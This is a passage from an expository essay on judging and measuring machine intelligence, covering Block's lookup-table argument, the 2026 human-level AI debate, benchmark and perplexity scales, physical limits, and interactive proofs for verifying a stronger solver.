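Suppose a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of questions. The tester picks *k* sequences at random and requires sensible replies to more than three quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the general capacity will succeed is then less than:

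e^(−*k*/16)

This is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Shieber took the idea from interactive proofs, in which a verifier asks a prover random questions until the chance of error is negligible.

The second step rules out memorisation. To have the general capacity, a lookup machine must store replies to at least half of all possible sequences, not just the few the tester tries. Since the number of sequences doubles with each character, a machine with *S* bits of storage can memorise conversations of only about log₂ *S* characters. The table applies this to several estimates of how much information the universe could hold. The times assume 200 words a minute and five characters a word.

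| Assumption about storage | Bits | Longest conversation | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit in each of the smallest meaningful volumes of space, rounded up | 10²⁰⁰ | 664 characters | 40 seconds |
| Limit from theories of quantum gravity | 10¹²⁰ | 399 characters | 24 seconds |
| Limit from counting quantum states, ignoring gravity | 10⁹⁰ | 299 characters | 18 seconds |
| The first estimate, if it were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10¹²⁰⁰ | 3,986 characters | 4 minutes |

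A machine that can hold sensible conversations for longer than this, whatever the questions, must be doing something other than looking up replies.

The limit is tighter when the machine has to answer promptly, because signals from distant parts of a huge store would arrive too late. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated that a store the size of the universe could support about 37 seconds of conversation if signals travelled instantly, but only 27 seconds if they travelled at the speed of light. A store one mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would support less than six seconds.

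The weakest part of the argument is the random sampling. Nobody can sample randomly from all possible sequences of questions, and real interrogators don't try. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, the interrogators often made small talk, so they tested only a small part of what people can talk about. A machine with good stored replies for small talk might do well in such a test without any general capacity. Shieber's conclusion therefore applies better to a long and varied examination than to most of the Turing tests researchers have run.

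### What Block can still say

Block anticipated the objection about size. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so his machine only had to be logically possible, even if the laws of physics rule it out. Shieber agrees that the Turing test fails as a logical proof, but he thinks this makes no practical difference, since anyone testing a real machine can assume it is smaller than the universe.

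Block also argued that anyone who adds a storage limit to rule out an enormous table has accepted that behaviour isn't enough to define intelligence, because how much a machine stores is a fact about its insides. But this is a small concession, because the tester doesn't have to open the machine to know that it satisfies the limit.

A more serious problem is that Shieber's argument rules out only pure memorisation. Block suggested combining a smaller table with tricks like ELIZA's. He thought that clever engineering might make such a machine good enough to pass as an ordinary person. It wouldn't need to be perfect, since people also misread questions, get bored and ramble. Shieber's argument doesn't exclude every such hybrid, though longer and more varied tests would make the tricks harder to sustain.

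Block's other example is a computer that works out what a person would type by calculating the motion of every particle in that person's body. It needs no enormous table, and it could run for years. Block thought it would arguably not be intelligent, but according to Shieber he later said this claim went too far. The comparison with a toaster is much less convincing here, because the computer would represent every step of a real person's thinking.

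The tester also has to know that the machine is working alone. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, much like the person who copied the grandmasters' moves.

Shieber says that he has answered only Block's argument and that another argument against the test might succeed. He assumes, without proving it, that a general capacity for conversation counts as intelligence if it doesn't depend on an enormous store. People who define intelligence by success, as Legg and Hutter do, can easily accept this assumption. By their definition, even Block's table would be intelligent if it succeeded widely enough.

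### Answers that nobody knew

If people write the replies in Block's table, it can't contain the solution to a problem that none of them can solve. A machine that solves an open problem is therefore not repeating a stored human solution. Neither Block nor Shieber makes this argument, but it follows from the way Block's team fills the table. The objection that a machine is only copying people thus becomes weaker as machines exceed people, although exceeding people is a handicap in the imitation game.

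In Block's story, the team had unlimited time, so they could solve the problem and store the answer. Real developers have not done that for problems that were still open when they trained their models. The solution might still be in a forgotten paper, so researchers need to search the literature before they call a result new. Combining known facts from several papers may be a modest achievement, but it is different from looking up a stored reply.

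But new answers don't completely remove Block's objection. In a footnote he says that a lookup table created by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent as one that people wrote, because looking things up is too simple. Such a table could contain solutions that nobody knew. Accidents like this are too unlikely to matter in practice. A random typist with 27 keys has about one chance in 10¹⁴³¹ of producing any particular text of 1,000 characters.

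Brute force is a more realistic worry. A program could generate every possible string of characters, shortest first, and give each one to a proof checker. If a proof existed, the program would eventually find it without any insight, so a new and correct answer doesn't guarantee intelligence.

But this kind of search becomes impractical for the same reason as the table. Suppose a computer had checked a billion billion strings every second since the Big Bang. It would have tried about 4 × 10³⁵ strings, enough to cover every string of up to 24 characters on a 27-key keyboard. If it could skip everything that didn't look like English, it would have reached about 118 characters, or roughly 20 words. Proofs of famous open problems are far longer.

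A program that finds a long proof in a few hours must therefore avoid nearly all the useless possibilities. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whom Block quotes, thought that the task of intelligence was "to avert the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". Block didn't want to include this in the definition of intelligence, because human brains may only postpone the explosion for long enough to get by. Avoiding the explosion can still be good evidence of intelligence.

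The evidence is strongest when the answer is long and the machine made few attempts. It is weaker when people have already reduced a problem to a search that a computer can finish, as they did for the red and blue colourings of the whole numbers. By this standard, OpenAI's October results are good evidence, since they took little computing and most weren't counterexamples. Copying and blind search are poor explanations for these results, although the results don't show that the model understands mathematics as people do.

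### The 2026 dispute over human-level AI

In February 2026 four researchers argued that the behaviour of language models already shows human-level intelligence. They were Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. (One of them is the linguist Leon Bergen, who is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.)

They use inference to the best explanation. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them saying that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand, and that "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". No single test is decisive, but success at many kinds of task strengthens the case, and they think machines should be judged the same way.

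Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes Chen and colleagues' three tiers of evidence for general intelligence. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues said the leading models had met the first two. They didn't think general intelligence required the third, because very few people reach it.

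In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the available information. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but not in a shop known to sell good imitations. Similarly, a short conversation is enough to show that a stranger is intelligent because we already know a lot about people. The same conversation with a language model is weaker evidence because we know that engineers built the model and trained it on human writing.

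*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), published in *Nature*, made a related objection. He argued that people and language models aren't comparable black boxes, because nobody fully understands how the human mind works, but engineers designed language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. In his view, this principle is enough to explain what the models do, without assuming any intelligence. To show that a machine had general intelligence, researchers would need evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

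Vannacci is right that the two cases differ, but his condition is too strict. A computer's mechanism always accounts for its behaviour, so no computer could meet the condition, even if it were better than people at everything. Yet he says that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle. People would also fail the condition if neuroscientists one day traced every word they say to the firing of their neurons, but nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent.

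Next-word prediction also describes how a model learns, not what it becomes. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) point out in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that natural selection favours whoever leaves the most descendants, but this doesn't make people "just next-child producers". Vannacci himself accepts that the steps inside a language model are hard to retrace, and Leon Bergen says that researchers don't understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems.

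Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In one study, language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings. But when the evidence was limited or contradictory, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers. Matching ratings can therefore hide a difference in judgement. The researchers found that difference by studying behaviour under other conditions, so the example supports using more varied behavioural tests rather than giving up on behaviour as evidence.

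Chen and colleagues therefore have a good case that the models' success needs a better explanation than stored replies or a few conversational tricks. They haven't shown that the models think as people do, or that they match people in every important ability. Their critics have shown that a correct answer is weaker evidence when it could come from the training data. New questions largely avoid this problem, so the superhuman tier is more informative than the other two.

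### Results in the superhuman tier

The evidence for that tier is much stronger than it was in February. AI systems have since refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and helped resolve many of the open problems that mathematical papers mention most often. If solving problems that experts had failed to solve for decades counts as a revolutionary breakthrough, machines have reached the third tier in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is less direct evidence of what a machine can do alone, because a mathematician worked on it with Claude for months.

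Quattrociocchi and colleagues had dismissed earlier AI solutions to some of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They argued that some of those problems had stayed open because they were obscure, and that the solutions mostly came from searching through and recombining existing techniques. Obscurity can't explain AI results on the most frequently mentioned problems in mathematics. Recombination may still explain many of them, but human mathematicians also rely on existing techniques, and blind search isn't enough to find the right combination among a vast number of wrong ones.

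These results don't establish general superintelligence, because machines needn't acquire abilities in the same order as people. Someone who proves a famous conjecture can almost always remember a new colleague's name the next day, but GPT-5 was skilled at mathematics without having this kind of memory.

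## Can ability be measured on a scale that does not stop at humans?

Even an exam that gives better answers higher marks can fail to distinguish a superintelligence from a very good student, because both may get everything right. This problem, called a ceiling effect, occurs when strong candidates all score near the maximum. Harder questions help for a while. Some researchers have instead looked for scales that don't use people as the standard, but each needs some other standard.

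### Why a test loses its grip

Item response theory is a statistical model that places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. In its simplest version, a test-taker of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7.

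A question gives the most information about a person's ability when its outcome is hardest to predict. This information is *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of a correct answer. The table shows what happens when every question has difficulty 0.

| Ability | Chance of a correct answer | Information per question | Questions needed to match 100 at ability 0 | Chance of a perfect score on 100 questions |
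|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 | Practically none |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | About 240 | 3 in a million |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | About 1,400 | 16% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | About 10,100 | 78% |

To get the same precision, a tester needs about 14 times as many questions at ability 4 and about 100 times as many at ability 6. A perfect score is worse, because it sets no upper limit on the test-taker's ability.

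Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling. If two of the 100 official answers are wrong, a flawless system scores 98 because its correct answers to those two questions are marked wrong. Its estimated ability under the model is then about 3.9.

Burnell and colleagues suggest item response theory as a more robust way to score their ten faculties than adding up results. But this method estimates a question's difficulty from how often test-takers get it right. If everybody in the human sample fails two questions, we can't tell from their results which is harder, or by how much. The upper part of the scale therefore has to be based on results from machines that sometimes get such questions right.

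Some scales have a ceiling by design. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, scores systems on ten axes, including planning, memory and economic output. On each axis he picks a lower anchor *L* and an upper anchor *U*, converts a raw result *r* to (*r* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*), and reduces anything above 1 to 1. If the upper anchor is the performance of an expert team, one of his suggestions, a system that matches the team and one that is ten times better both score 1.

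### A score over all computable tasks

The Legg–Hutter score doesn't mention people. In *Universal Intelligence*, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Almost any test fits this pattern. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. The agent's score is:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^−*K*(*μ*) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

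- *π* is the agent, which means any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, including the rewards it gives.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
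- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. The objection has some force, because a rule for choosing between explanations doesn't obviously tell us which tasks matter most.

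The score ranks simple agents sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can do only one thing, and that thing is fairly complex. An agent that just records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats them scores higher. Looking ahead also helps. Suppose an agent in a playground can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. An agent that considers only the next reward never climbs, though climbing would earn it more than five times as much over two turns.

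AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its world, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it updates those probabilities and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. It explores when it expects the knowledge to increase its future reward.

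AIXI has the best weighted average, but it isn't the best in every environment. Suppose a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note for a "yes" and keeping it for a "no". By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will certainly answer "yes", but this stranger shoots anyone who says "yes" to that note. A player too dim to see the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter wanted to measure whether an agent does what is most likely to succeed, so this kind of luck shouldn't count for much.

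Nobody can build AIXI or calculate anyone's exact score, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter therefore call their formula a definition, not a practical test. They didn't know where people would come on the scale, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher, since much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory information. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a method of learning, so it is fair to compare it with a language model's training method, or to compare the finished model with an AIXI that has seen the same data.

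### Who chooses the weights?

The agent with the higher score can depend entirely on the weights. Suppose there are only three tasks, and two agents earn these rewards:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.575 | 0.275 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5375 | 0.725 |

A is slightly ahead with the original weights because of one simple task, but reversing the weights puts B well ahead, although neither agent has changed.

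In the real formula, the weights depend on the "reference machine", the computer or programming language in which the tester measures program length. Chess takes only a few bits to describe in a language with a built-in command for it, but may take thousands in another. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes complexity by at most a constant number of bits. But the weights are powers of two, so a shift of just 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. In the toy case, a shift of two bits is enough to reverse the order.

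Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how heavily the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For an ordinary AIXI, there is an environment that gives no further reward after the first action AIXI would take, but full reward forever after any other first action. Some reference machine gives this one environment 99 percent of the total weight. Measured that way, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.99. The score of any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can be brought as close as you like to the maximum by choosing a suitable reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

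Leike and Hutter agree that their rigged machines are unnatural choices, but they could not say what makes a machine natural. One possible test is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine with a short program. A rigged machine can pass this test. One of theirs needs only about seven extra bits to imitate an ordinary machine when the permitted error is 1 percent. Requiring a short program in the other direction as well would exclude more of the rigged machines, but somebody would still have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to avoid this choice by averaging over how easily machines imitate one another, but found that no stable average exists.

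Another reply is to avoid weights and call one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Across all computable environments, no agent meets this standard against any other, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes any other behavior.

The comparison can work on a smaller set of tasks. Genewein and colleagues suggest counting only tasks of present or future human interest, or giving them more weight. Restricting the tasks brings human judgement back, but only to choose them, so the scale can still extend far beyond human performance. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score as a conceptual guide and don't propose to calculate it.

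Leike and Hutter also showed that a lookup table can score as close to AIXI as you like if it stores AIXI's actions for long enough. This table is Block's machine, and it scores well because the measure, like the Turing test, is based only on behaviour.

### Versions that a computer can run

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has spent much of his career turning ideas like these into tests. In the late 1990s he and Neus Minaya-Collado designed the C-test, which asks people or machines to continue sequences of letters. An easy one begins a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and a harder one begins a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g). They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a measure by Leonid Levin that also counts running time:

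*Kt* = program length in bits + log₂(number of steps)

A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a complexity of 30. Because the measure penalises slow programs, a computer can find the best one by trying programs in order. The difficulty of a sequence is therefore calculated mathematically, not from how many people got it wrong, so the test can include sequences that everyone fails.

People did find the more complex sequences harder, and their results agreed fairly well with their scores on an ordinary intelligence test. But in 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of under a thousand lines that got about average scores on several IQ tests, many of which use similar puzzles. The program could do almost nothing else. A purely mathematical measure of difficulty therefore doesn't guarantee that a test measures general intelligence.

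In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed a test with interactive environments, closer to the Legg–Hutter score. It gets harder after each success and has no hardest level, and the tester can stop at any time and get a rough estimate. In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a simplified version to people and to Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm, and the two got similar scores. Since Q-learning can't hold a conversation or plan a holiday, the most likely explanation is that the few small artificial environments did not test most of what people are good at.

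### Learning speed instead of skill

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in 2019 that intelligence should be measured as efficiency at acquiring new skills, not as skill itself. A developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task by using enough training data or by building the solution into the program. Roughly, Chollet's measure is the skill a system reaches on unfamiliar problems, with more credit for problems further from what it has seen, divided by the prior knowledge and experience it needed. By this definition, a system that masters a game after ten rounds is more intelligent than one that plays equally well after ten million.

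A language model trained on trillions of words can therefore be very skilled without being very intelligent. Critics can reply that evolution also prepared people over a long time. Chollet treats this inheritance as prior knowledge, but nobody knows how to quantify it.

Chollet's full formula uses Kolmogorov complexity and is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's. His practical substitute was ARC, the coloured-grid puzzles that Morris and colleagues used in their jaggedness example. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples, using only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

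AI systems now score highly on the first two versions of the ARC-AGI test. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5 percent on the first, using an enormous amount of computing. When the second version appeared in March 2025, language models without extra reasoning scored zero. Less than a year later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent, compared with about 60 percent for an average human test-taker. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions and compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. The leading models scored below 1 percent at its launch.

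That last rule comes closest to what Chollet wanted to measure, but the scoring caps the credit for beating the human baseline, and scores in the first two versions stop at 100 percent. So ARC tests whether machines learn as efficiently as people, and it would need a different scoring rule to measure how much more efficiently they learn. Learning efficiency itself can exceed the human level. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI's method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes possible, on average over all computable environments, which gives learning efficiency a theoretical limit that does not depend on human performance.

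### Ratings, task lengths and linked benchmarks

Games offer the simplest scale without a human ceiling, because a strong player can always face a stronger one. In the Elo system, which chess uses, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half, of:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

This is the item response formula with an opponent in place of a question. One unit of ability equals about 174 rating points. A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 76 percent. With an 800-point lead, the expected score is 99 percent, which is again too close to the maximum to measure well. Testers avoid this problem by matching programs against others of similar strength and adding up the rating differences.

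The scale assumes that strength is one quantity, so that whoever beats a strong player will also beat a weak one. The Go program that beat KataGo and lost to amateurs is a counterexample. Ratings are also comparable only among players who play each other. The best chess programs are rated around 3,600 and Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2,882, but the programs earned their ratings mostly against other programs. And a rating measures the chance of beating someone, so it doesn't show how well a player understands chess or would do at anything else.

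METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks an AI can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on software and research tasks, then estimate the task length at which a system succeeds half of the time. This scale has no upper limit, and a figure such as "ten hours" is easy to understand. But a task may take a long time because it is difficult, or just because it has many easy steps. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that the results were consistent with a constant risk of failure per hour of work. If that holds, a system that completes half of ten-hour tasks would complete 80 percent of tasks that take about three hours, and would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take about nine minutes.

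The measure also needs enough long tasks. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 98 hours. The range was so wide because the model had succeeded at nearly every task in the collection. More long tasks would fix that. The deeper problem is that when no person can do a task, there is nobody to time. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but that doesn't show how long a proof would take them. A tester could estimate how long people would have needed, or count the steps in the machine's solution, but neither would measure the time people actually take.

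Linked benchmarks dispense with human times. In 2025 Anson Ho and colleagues, mostly at the research institute Epoch AI, fitted one model to the results of many AI systems on many benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the system's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Suppose *α* is 1 for two benchmarks, and system X scores 50 percent on the easier one and 12 percent on the harder one. The harder benchmark is then about 2 units more difficult. If system Y scores 73 percent on the harder benchmark, it is 1 unit above that benchmark and 3 units above X. Y would be expected to score 95 percent on the easier benchmark, which could hardly have shown the difference.

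Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, without reference to human performance. Genewein and colleagues call the method "benchmark stitching" and consider it a sound basis for extrapolating AI progress.

Using the index still means assuming that one number can summarise a system, which is a strong assumption when the system is much better at some tasks than others. As with IQ, the units may be uneven, because the shape of the formula determines their size. Every link also adds error. If each link has an independent uncertainty of 0.2 units, the total after nine links is 0.6. People choose the benchmarks, often because current models do badly on them, so the index partly reflects what researchers find interesting to test.

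### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that needs no benchmark questions at all. A language model reads a text and, before each token (a word or part of a word), assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has *N* tokens, then:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

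A lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues for this measure. He argues that most techniques in modern AI merely harness an intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor. Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in less space. The idea is linked to AIXI, which relies on an ideal predictor. Genewein and colleagues say that training a huge model to predict text can be seen as approximating universal compression with limited resources.

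overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports Pachocki's figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss, of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI measures these values on its own internal source code, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*. If the logarithms are natural, the whole range from GPT-3.5 to the mathematical model is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Nothing in those numbers would have told anyone that groundbreaking mathematics would begin at 0.76.

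On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which they called their "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be.

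Perplexity is a poor measure of how far machines are from people in ability. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even rather small language models, which were far below people at most other things. A limit at, say, 0.70 would be a limit on how well machines predict text, and somebody would have to work out separately how far above people that would put them.

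Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which are listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test. And a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

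Kaplan's figures support the complaint about reinforcement learning. The index in the table is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index, because o1 had learned to reason step by step. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but ranks third. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet have almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The index has its own weaknesses, but they are unlikely to explain differences this large.

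Other commentators found similar gaps. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. It still supports using perplexity as one measure among several. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress perplexity fails to capture. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, the capabilities index at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as it did for the best such models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, particularly if a cap led companies to put all their effort into other methods.

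Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 3. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into three, their losses per token are 1.5 and 1. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but the companies would also have to test on the same text. At present each tests on its own code, and Kaplan thinks only the slopes of the curves are comparable.

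Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's objections count more against using perplexity alone than against Pachocki's whole plan. Kaplan also works for a competitor, though one that published its own data in reply. On the evidence so far, perplexity measures the predictor inside an AI system well but the finished system's abilities poorly. OpenAI's own finding that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower perplexity also supports this, because such reasoning helps greatly with mathematics and programming.

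Perplexity also has a floor, because every text is partly unpredictable. No intelligence can predict a random password or the result of a coin toss, for example. Nobody knows exactly where the floor is for ordinary writing or code. As models approach it, a large gain in ability could produce only a very small fall in perplexity, which would be another form of the ceiling effect.

### How much room is there above us?

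A scale can extend past human level only if there is ability above that level to measure. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on any superintelligence, which they say would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

Physics limits how fast signals travel and how much information fits into a finite space, and it sets a minimum on the energy computing takes. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at that minimum. If all of its 100 billion neurons fired at their maximum rate of 200 times a second, they would produce 2 × 10¹³ signals a second, or one for every 350 million possible erasures. A single neural signal may involve a lot of computation, but physics evidently allows far more computation than the brain performs.

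Other limits may matter sooner. Even a very fast mind has to wait for experiments it can't simulate and for the things it builds to be finished. Measurements are never exact, and in some systems small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days. A much better mind with the same instruments might gain even less.

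Mathematics sets limits too. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Complexity theory studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Some of its limits rest on unproved conjectures, which makes them less certain than they look, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed. Even proved limits usually concern the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often do far better in practice. They also say that these limits do not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as "curing" ageing or simulating a whole human brain.

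People already do some tasks as well as possible. Anyone who has learned noughts and crosses can always force a draw, and a superintelligence could do no better against them. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play in checkers also ends in a draw, so even the best possible player can't beat an opponent who makes no mistakes. Chance can also limit performance. In Legg and Hutter's game with two fair coins, always guessing one head wins half of the time, and greater intelligence can't improve on that.

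A complex environment doesn't guarantee that more capable agents can score higher either. Legg and Hutter describe an environment full of intricate patterns that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that understood every pattern would score the same as one that did nothing.

Chess lies between these cases. The best programs play far better than people, but from the normal starting position they draw most of their games against each other, so further improvement hardly shows in their results. Organisers of computer tournaments now make them start from unbalanced openings, with each program playing both sides in turn. More games then have a winner, so the results again show differences in strength.

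## How can people recognise an intelligence greater than their own?

A beginner can tell which of two chess programs won a game, even if both would beat the beginner easily, because the rules settle who won. Most work has no such rules. If a machine proposes a new theory of inflation or a new medical treatment, people have to judge an answer that none of them could have produced. Judges who can't follow the reasoning may be unable to tell a brilliant answer from a confident mistake.

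### Checking is often easier than finding

In the logic problem 3-SAT, 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false. But a patient person can check in about an hour whether a given combination meets every condition. Complexity theorists suspect that many problems like this are much harder to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it.

A judge can therefore grade a solver far more capable than they are, as long as the solver says a working combination exists and provides it. If the machine reports that no combination works, it has none to show, and the judge would apparently have to try all 10³⁰ combinations or trust the machine.

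In the 1980s computer scientists developed the interactive proof, which lets a weak verifier check a much more powerful prover's claim by asking it questions chosen partly at random. A colour-blind man can use the same idea to check a friend's claim that two balls, which look identical to him, are different colours. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the friend is right every time, the balls must differ in some way that only the friend can see.

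### Telling two graphs apart

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson described a mathematical version in 1986. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, but no renaming turns one into the other. With thousands of points, the difference can be very hard to see. A prover who claims that two graphs are isomorphic can simply show the renaming. A prover who claims that they aren't has nothing similar to show, so the verifier runs a test:

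1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick graph A or graph B.
2. The verifier renames the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. They repeat this with a new coin toss and a new renaming.

If the graphs really are different, a powerful enough prover can compare the scrambled graph with both originals and will always be right. If they are isomorphic, a scrambled copy of A looks exactly like a scrambled copy of B. Nothing in it depends on the coin, so even an unlimited intellect can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly in *k* rounds is:

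(1/2)^*k*

If the prover's claim about the graphs is false, its chance of surviving 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576, so surviving them is strong evidence that the claim is true.

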